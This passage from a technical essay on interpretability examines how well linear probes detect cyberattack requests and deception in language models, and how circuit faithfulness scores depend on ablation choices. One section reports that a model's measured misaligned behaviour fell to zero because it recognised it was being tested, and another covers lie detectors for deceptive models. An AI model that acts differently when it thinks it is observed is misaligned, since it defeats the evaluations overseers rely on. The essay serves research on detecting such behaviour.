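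The most informative comparison uses the set in the first row of the table, which Tiwari and colleagues chose without gradients of the model's answer. They selected the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, based on how strongly each feature fired and how closely it aligned with the probe. Removing these features changed the probe's score more than removing any other set. It also flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly as many as the 18.1 per cent flipped by removing the whole truth direction in a separate test. The features that mattered most to the probe therefore also mattered to the model, once the ranking included their activation. The weak result for probe-aligned features is evidence against judging features by their angle to the probe, but it does not show that the probe detected information the model does not use.

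## When a probe only has to predict

A probe can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the activation that the probe reads. For example, a chatbot operator who wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks can rely on a by-product of the model's computation, provided that it reliably accompanies such requests. Evidence that some features near a truth probe's direction have little effect on a model's answers is therefore not a reason to reject the probe as a detector.

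A detection claim needs other evidence because it is about new inputs. The operator needs to know how well the probe works on kinds of input missing from its training data and how many of its alarms will be false. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text shows whether reading the activations adds anything. The probe may also have learned to recognise something that merely accompanied the event in the training data.

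### False alarms when the event is rare

Suppose that a probe catches 95 per cent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, and that one case in 1,000 is real. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are real, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9 in 100. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f},$$

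where $\pi$ is the frequency of real cases, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate.

On a test set with equal numbers of real and harmless cases, 99 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be correct. When only one case in 1,000 is real, catching every real case would hardly raise the share of alarms that are correct. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Many studies of probes report only AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random real case above a random harmless one. AUROC does not depend on how common real cases are, so even a high value does not show how many alarms will be false.

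Whether it is good enough for 9 in 100 alarms to be correct depends on how the operator responds to them. Closing every flagged account would punish more than ten innocent users for each guilty one. But as a first filter, the probe would leave only about 1 per cent of cases for a slower, more careful check.

### Detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash at every token of the prompt. The training data included attacks, ordinary traffic and harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Every test set differed in kind from the training and validation data, and very long prompts did not appear in training at all. For comparison, Kramár and colleagues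 had three Gemini models read each prompt and classify it. The figures below are error rates in per cent:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 14.09 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 |
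| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.71 | 16.01 | 13.42 | 20.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 25.50 | 11.37 | 55.41 | 27.41 |
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05 | 0.5 | 11.41 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.07 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.71 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 6.04 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 20.85 |

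The linear probe missed about 14 per cent of short attacks but almost all long ones. It scores a prompt of $n$ tokens by averaging over all of them,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length a short request hardly changes the average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

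The maximum probe has the opposite weakness, because each of its 20 heads takes the highest score at any token and a long prompt therefore gives many more chances for a false alarm. It missed no long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts. The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked. It reduced the share of long attacks the probe missed to 1.34 per cent, but training required 22 times the resources.

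If one short prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12 per cent of the rolling-window probe's alarms would be real, compared with 23 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both catch the same share of short attacks, so the difference comes entirely from their false-alarm rates, which are 0.7 per cent for the probe and 0.3 per cent for Gemini. In their overall score, Kramár and colleagues give the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, this weighting treats one missed attack as being as bad as about 100 false alarms.

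On that overall score, where lower is better, the rolling-window probe got 2.64 per cent. Among the three language models, Flash got 2.04, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21 and Flash Lite 3.71. Kramár and colleagues singled out the rolling-window probe after comparing test results, so its score may be slightly too good. But running it takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run a language model, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. When they used the probe for the clear cases and passed about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

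These results are a good argument for using probes because they need less compute. They are not evidence that activations reveal anything about a prompt that a reader of the text would miss, since the best language model scored better overall. This distinction matters more in lie detection, because a model may internally represent its answer as false even when nothing in the transcript shows it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors tested on an earlier collection of lies by language models often failed to generalize from one type of lie to another. They performed worst when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie, which is where a probe would be most useful.

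### What deception probes respond to

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) proposed several probes meant to detect deception in general. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt three of them for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The instruction probe is trained on true scientific statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The role-play probe is trained on stories in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The self-description probe uses only the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" in answer to the question "Are you being deceptive?".

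To test the probes, von Klinski and colleagues gave models 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They asked each persona roughly 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality, and also asked the model the same questions as an ordinary assistant. They tested whether the probes ranked the assistant's correct answers above the persona's false ones.

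In this first test, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). In a second version, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built three sets in which something that usually accompanies truth accompanied the false answer instead. In one, the task was to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe had to score "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, higher than "[11]".

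The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer above every true one:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | False answer more likely | Persona believes falsehood | False answer obeys instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
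| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction probe did well when the two answers had different prompts, but fell below chance when they had the same prompt. Its score of 0.170 on the last test suggests that it responds largely to whether the model is following instructions, which is unsurprising because its training data differed only in the instruction. The role-play probe did better but also failed the last test. The self-description probe separated the answers perfectly in one test, but in the wrong direction. An operator could correct for this only if they knew beforehand that it would happen.

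Not all of these results should be called failures to detect deception. A model that plays a flat-earther because it was instructed to is not obviously deceiving anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues chose to count any contradiction of the ordinary assistant's beliefs as a lie, because users see the same false content either way. Under the shared persona prompt, the true answer is also out of character, so a probe for departures from an assigned role might reasonably flag it. The results are a bigger problem for probes meant to detect falsehoods than for probes meant to detect an intention to mislead.

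They trained their own probe on simple facts, including cases in which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. They acknowledge that this training partly explains its perfect scores on the three special tests. Its score of 0.976 with the shared persona prompt is better evidence, because it was not trained on these personas. Passing the three tests does not guarantee success elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, another group's probe scored almost perfectly on all three but only 0.171 with the shared prompt, so some further confound probably remains.

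One response is to give up on a general detector. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single improved probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper bound. They also attribute 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance to the pair of instructions used to train the probe, which fits the instruction probe's sensitivity to instructions.

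### Perfect accuracy from the format

Testing a probe on new topics does not rule out a confound that is also present in the new data. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie prompt opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game.

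In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined a similar problem in research on reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which researchers associate with deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100 per cent accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark with its own vocabulary and layout, so a probe could get every label right by recognising the benchmark.

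They then used regression to remove the part of the activations that the source benchmark, number of answer options and response length could predict. A new probe on what remained was about 33.5 per cent accurate, where chance is 33.3 per cent. They conclude that format explains all of the original accuracy.

This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Each of the three types of reasoning came from its own source, so subtracting what the source predicts also subtracts everything the reasoning type predicts linearly. This erases the label much as LEACE would, and accuracy would have dropped to about chance even if the model represented the three types differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal.

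As another check, they report 33.3 per cent accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of answer options, which is hard to reconcile with the data. Only the abductive questions had two options, so such a classifier should identify all of them and guess half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of about 67 per cent.

The study does establish that the original score of 100 per cent is consistent with both explanations. A control task would not have exposed the problem, because the probe can succeed without memorising. Researchers can fix it by breaking the link between label and format, either by writing all three kinds of question in the same format or by comparing types of reasoning within one benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues recommend both, and also advise reporting how well a probe can predict the source.

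### When success on a proxy is enough

A detector that relies on a confound can still be useful while the correlation holds. If all deceptive prompts began with a fiction game, a probe for fiction games would catch them. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team advocated a similar attitude, *pragmatic interpretability*, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Disappointed by progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks, the team now recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety and measuring progress on a proxy task, a related problem testable on today's models. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and probes, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

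The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of the mechanism. The example supports the claim that partial understanding can be useful, although the team notes that side effects of such interventions are hard to rule out.

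The team also credits proxy tasks with correcting its own expectations. It had predicted that probes built on SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but this was mostly wrong. Better scores for reconstructing activations had not revealed the problem. However, the team warns that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception.

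Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic approach assumes what it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They see the poor generalisation of SAE probes as an example, because the training data did not determine which features would keep working. They argue that one cannot predict when a method will fail without knowing what it has identified and under what assumptions. A causal account would specify which assumption to check before deployment.

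The reply's logic is sound, and the reasoning-type probe illustrates it, because format and reasoning explained the probe's success equally well. But separating such explanations doesn't always require causal knowledge of the network. Von Klinski and colleagues exposed several confounds by changing the prompts and answers, without editing activations. The DeepMind team likewise tells researchers to ask how a proxy might diverge from their goal and to test on different data. But this approach covers only the confounds that somebody thought to test. Causal evidence would reduce the guesswork, but researchers also test interventions on particular inputs, and the model may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism on new ones.

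Whether the model uses what the probe detects matters again when someone offers the probe's reading as an explanation. Suppose a deception probe fires on a false answer, and an investigator concludes that the model gave the answer because it intended to deceive. The probe might instead have fired because of an unusual instruction that had nothing to do with the error. To support the explanation, the investigator would have to change the supposed intention while disturbing little else, and check whether the answer changes.

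Whether the model uses the information a probe reads also matters when the model or its data will change. Retraining the model changes its activations but not the probe's weights. If the probe reads a by-product that the model does not use, retraining may remove it without changing the behaviour. If the model relies on the information, further training on the same task tends to preserve it in some form, but perhaps along a direction that the old probe does not read. Evidence of causal use is therefore some reason to expect that the operator could train a new probe after an update, but they would still have to measure its misses and false alarms on the new model.

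## How circuit faithfulness is measured, and why the scores vary

Even when a probe reads information the model uses, it covers only one point in the computation. Circuit researchers make the broader claim that they have found the parts of the network that carry a behaviour from input to output. They usually support this claim with a faithfulness score, which they calculate by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing the result with the full model. The score depends on how they ablate, so the same circuit can score nearly perfectly in one test and poorly in another.

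### A circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

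The measure of performance was the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the repeated one. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. To see whether GPT-2 does something similar, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, so that no answer was right. They then replaced one head's activation with its value from the copy, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen destination, keeping the other attention heads at their original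 values. If the logit difference dropped, those routes carried information the task needs.

With the output as the destination, three heads stood out. They attended mostly to the correct name and seemed to copy it. Wang and colleagues then made those heads the destination, found four more that influenced where they attended, and continued back towards the input. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

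| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
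| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

They tested some of these roles separately. For example, they computed what a name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. They found the backup heads by accident, when ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

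### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. To compute $F(C)$, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The faithfulness gap was

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46,$$

or 13 per cent of 3.56. The circuit therefore achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

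That figure is for the 26 heads together with all the MLPs, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in this test. Ablating every MLP after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the heads could not have done the task without those MLPs.

The whole network would get a perfect faithfulness score, because there is nothing outside it to ablate. A score therefore means little unless the circuit's size is reported with it. The IOI circuit contains only 1.1 per cent of the possible pairs of a head and a token position.

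A small circuit with a perfect score can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either of them works. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful, though the model uses both. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a test of completeness. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

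should be small, meaning that the circuit and the model respond alike when both lose $K$. If a researcher has found only one of the two identical circuits and takes $K$ to be all of it, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still succeeds with the other one.

The whole network passes this test too, so a third one, minimality, penalises unnecessary parts. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ for which

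$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, removing $v$ should matter at least once some other components are gone. In the example with two identical circuits, a component of one becomes important when the other is missing.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, which gave small incompleteness scores. But when they searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time to $K$, they found a score of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. The sets that produced such scores mixed heads from several classes, and they could not explain these sets. They acknowledge that the circuit fails the most challenging tests.

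Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Wang and colleagues required a change of at least 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference, and two of the backup heads changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41. Because the score is an absolute value, a head can also pass if removing it improves performance. For example, ablating the third name mover after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

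High faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out all the backup and negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. But when they ablated random subsets or whole classes of heads, the full model did much better than the 13-head circuit after the same ablation, which made the smaller circuit's incompleteness obvious. The step-by-step search, however, found similarly bad cases for both circuits.

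Under this explanation, the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, so repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. This supports the duplicate-detection part of the account, although, as they point out, someone could have thought of the trick without knowing the circuit.

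### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that a researcher has to make when ablating everything outside the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies of where and how models carry out a task, and no two made all six choices the same way.

The researcher must first choose the circuit's granularity, which is the size of its units. These can be whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE features. A circuit of heads cannot separate two functions that share a head, while a circuit of SAE features may need hundreds of parts.

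What an ablation replaces depends on the type of component it targets. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, replaces its output for every later part of the network. Ablating an edge replaces that output for only one recipient, so a head can still influence one later head but not another. An ablation can also target a complete path from input to output, as in causal scrubbing, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

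Ablation replaces a component's original activation with something else. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary because later layers may depend on the component's average output, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. Another option is to add random noise to the token embeddings and use the resulting activations. Both zeros and noise can push the model far outside its usual range of activations. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, uses its activation on another prompt, usually a "corrupted" version of the original with a crucial detail changed. Mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the inputs. If every sentence in the reference set requires a name as its next word, the ablation doesn't remove the information that a name is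 needed.

Token positions matter because a head may belong to the circuit at one token but not at another. In the IOI circuit, the name movers belong only at the last token. A researcher can keep such restrictions or include each head at every position.

The last two choices are the direction of the edit and whether to edit the circuit or its complement, meaning everything outside it. Together they give four different tests:

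| Input | Edit | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Corrupt the circuit | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The model succeeds |
| Original | Corrupt the complement | The model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | The model still fails |

Restoring the circuit and corrupting everything outside it are different tests, although both should reproduce the full model's answer. When a researcher restores a head's activation in a corrupted run, every later component receives it, including those outside the circuit. Corrupting all the edges outside the circuit prevents this, so information from the original input can travel only by the proposed routes.

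### What happened to the 87 per cent

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with different ablation choices. Wang and colleagues had described connections between particular heads at particular token positions, but had tested them by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores were substantially higher. The median score was well over 100 per cent when they used both edges and the specified token positions, the test closest to the original hypothesis.

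A score above 100 per cent is no better than one equally far below it. It means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because the ablation removed something that normally weakens that preference.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring the token positions in the circuit's definition also consistently lowered scores. With mean ablation, scores rose steadily with the size of the reference set, for which Wang and colleagues had used about seven sentences per template. The circuit also did better when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary ... John", than when it came second.

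Wang and colleagues' tables may contain an example of this sensitivity. In one entry of their minimality results, the intact circuit seems to have a logit difference of 2.62, which would be 74 per cent of the full model's instead of 87 per cent. A different sample of sentences might explain the discrepancy.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One describes how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to about a third, the rate expected from guessing. Resample ablation reduced it to zero, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored zero under resampling. The researchers who proposed it wanted to locate where recall happens, not to find the complete circuit, so the result does not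 refute them. But it shows that a score can depend heavily on what the replacement activations add, as well as on what the ablation removes.

### Averages and single prompts

The order of two arithmetic steps can also change a faithfulness score. Write $d_M$ for the full model's logit difference on a prompt and $d_C$ for the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged each over all prompts before dividing, which gives a ratio of means:

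$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_C]}{\mathbb{E}[d_M]}.$$

One could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages, which gives a mean of ratios:

$$100 \times \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_C}{d_M}\right].$$

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both pairs average 3, so the ratio of means is 100 per cent. But the ratios for the separate prompts are 200 and 80 per cent, so the mean of ratios is 140 per cent. The circuit is wrong by one logit on each prompt, in opposite directions, so the errors cancel in the ratio of means. The mean of ratios gives much more weight to the error on the first prompt because the full model's logit difference there is small.

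On the IOI circuit, the mean of ratios was substantially higher than the ratio of means. Scores also varied widely between prompts. Within some groups, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many single prompts, and recommended that researchers also report the worst cases.

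Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores are mostly harmless. They studied circuits for IOI and two other tasks, one of which was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For each prompt, they measured how much the preference for the correct answer changed between the corrupted input and the original. Calling this change $Q_M$ for the full model and $Q_C$ for the circuit, they defined unfaithfulness as

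$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right|.$$

On one prompt about verb agreement, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. Adding more edges raised it to about 80, although a larger circuit should normally be closer to the full model. The worst scores tended to occur where $Q_M$ was close to zero, because dividing by it turned even a small error into a huge ratio. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap without dividing, as $|Q_C - Q_M|$, it tended to be smaller on these prompts.

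Circuits of a fixed size do worse on prompts where the model's response is weak. When the response weakens, the most important edges contribute much less, but the many minor edges contribute about as much as before. The minor edges left out of the circuit therefore make up a larger share of the total.

Near-zero denominators account well for scores in the thousands of per cent, but not for all of the scatter. In the example with logit differences of 1 and 5, neither denominator is close to zero, yet the average score is perfect despite an error on both prompts. The average of $|d_C - d_M|$, which is 1 in that case, would show the errors without exaggerating either.

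### Circuits that scored 3.48 and 0.07

Some published circuits have average scores far from 1. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for circuits that process garden path sentences, which first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" begins a new clause. In another type of sentence, "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop or continue with "was".

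Hanna and Mueller built their circuits from SAE features, keeping those with an estimated effect above a threshold. They then set all other features to zero and computed

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)}{m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)}\right],$$

where $m$ is the difference in logits between the two continuations of sentence $x$, and $\varnothing$ stands for the model with all features ablated. They kept every feature in the earliest layers for free, because those features mostly detect individual words.

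| Model | "The politician signed the bill" type | "The guitarist knew the song" type |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The circuit with a score of 3.48 had 65 features. Hanna and Mueller suspect that it lacked many features favouring the comma, which would have counteracted those favouring "was". When they lowered the threshold to include more features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. The score is also a mean of ratios, so a few sentences with small denominators could have raised it.

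Reaching a score near 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Hanna and Mueller therefore don't claim to have described the full mechanism. They claim that particular features affect the model's choice, and they have better evidence for this. In Pythia, they turned up features that detect subjects, turned off those that detect objects, and made a related change to features for the ends of clauses. This reversed the model's preference for the comma, whereas changing the same number of random features did nothing. The result held on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type. A low faithfulness score is evidence against a circuit as a complete account, but some of its parts may still have the effects that the researchers attribute to them.

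### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

Nobody knows a trained model's correct circuit in advance, so it is hard to say which faithfulness test gives the right answer. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a network's weights. One of these networks reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For "yxzxw", the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

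The network has an edge from the input to its second attention layer, and the program uses only the letter positions from that edge. If a researcher replaces the edge's activation with one from another string of the same length, the positions stay the same, so the network still works and the edge appears unnecessary. If the researcher replaces the activation with zero, the positions are lost and the network fails. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

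The choice of ablation had already affected an evaluation of circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues, who developed ACDC, tested it and two other methods, treating the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct one. But all three methods find circuits by resample ablation or an approximation to it, so they appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed the two other methods to work on edges and compared the output of all three with the circuit required under resample ablation instead. All three then recovered that circuit perfectly.

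Miller and colleagues take the view that differing scores need not be errors, because each type of ablation tests something different. In their example, a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that lead GPT-2 to predict a name should use zero ablation. A researcher who takes that step for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between the names should use mean ablation.

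The reply is convincing for replacement values, because each one leaves different information in the network, but it does not apply to every choice. The size of the reference set, such as seven sentences per template for the IOI circuit, affects how well a researcher estimates an average but does not change the question being tested. Some choices also follow from the hypothesis. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit defined by edges and token positions should be tested by ablating edges at those positions. The IOI circuit's median score on that test was well above 100 per cent.

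The reply also makes a high score easier to get, because a researcher can try several ablations, report the one with the best score, and claim that it tests the question they meant to ask. Choosing the ablation method beforehand and stating which information it leaves in place would prevent this.

### Whether another sample gives the same circuit

A faithfulness score evaluates a circuit that a researcher has already found. According to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard's *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced formal hypothesis tests for faithfulness, but these tests also apply only to a fixed circuit. They do not show whether the search would have found the same circuit with different prompts.

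Méloux and colleagues examined this by repeating the search many times. They used IOI, verb agreement and a task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, and ran them on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they calculated the Jaccard index,

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

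| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Bootstrap resampling draws a new dataset at random from the original, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, which corresponds to sharing about 89 per cent of edges. The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement.

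Part of the instability comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact patching is too slow for most purposes, so researchers usually estimate the effect with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the output. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search then keeps only edges with a high enough average score, so a small change in an average can add or remove an edge.

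Settings that researchers rarely discuss can matter even more than the data. On the task with years, two configurations of the search in the instruction-tuned Llama model produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet their circuit errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20, so that score gave no good reason to prefer either one.

The instability on IOI is harder to interpret. In the same model, two configurations found circuits that shared only one edge. The larger circuit had nine edges, and both circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of the prompts. Because both mostly fail at the task, their small overlap is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

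Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability from the identifiability problem that Joshi and colleagues describe, which would remain even with unlimited data. Better estimates can reduce the instability but cannot solve that problem. Wu and colleagues made some progress on the estimates. They improved a popular version of EAP that moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. If $a^k$ is an activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient of the output with respect to it, the older method scores the activation as

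$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k,$$

and theirs, which they call CEAP, scores it as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k).$$

Unlike the older method, CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first of two steps and from 3 to 4 in the second, and the output rises equally until the activation reaches 3, then stays flat. The gradients are 1 and 0. The older method gives a score of 2, whereas CEAP gives 3, the actual change in the output. In tests on four models, the circuits CEAP found from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those from the older method, and often more.

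Better estimates did not help with rephrased prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately and compared the circuits across templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on other tasks and in a small Pythia model.

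These results seem to conflict with the average of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrased prompts. However, they found one circuit for each dataset, so averaging may have hidden differences between prompts. They also left out paraphrases for verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues saw the two separate groups.

If circuits depend on the template, a researcher who averages over 15 templates may describe a mixture that the model never uses as a whole. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may even be unattainable, because people can phrase the same task in endless ways. This is a bold conclusion to draw from short, formulaic prompts and small models, and many phrasings may share a few circuits. In one of their examples, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt and patched it into the model's run on another, and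 the model then favoured singular verbs. This result should worry anyone who hopes to control a model by editing its circuits.

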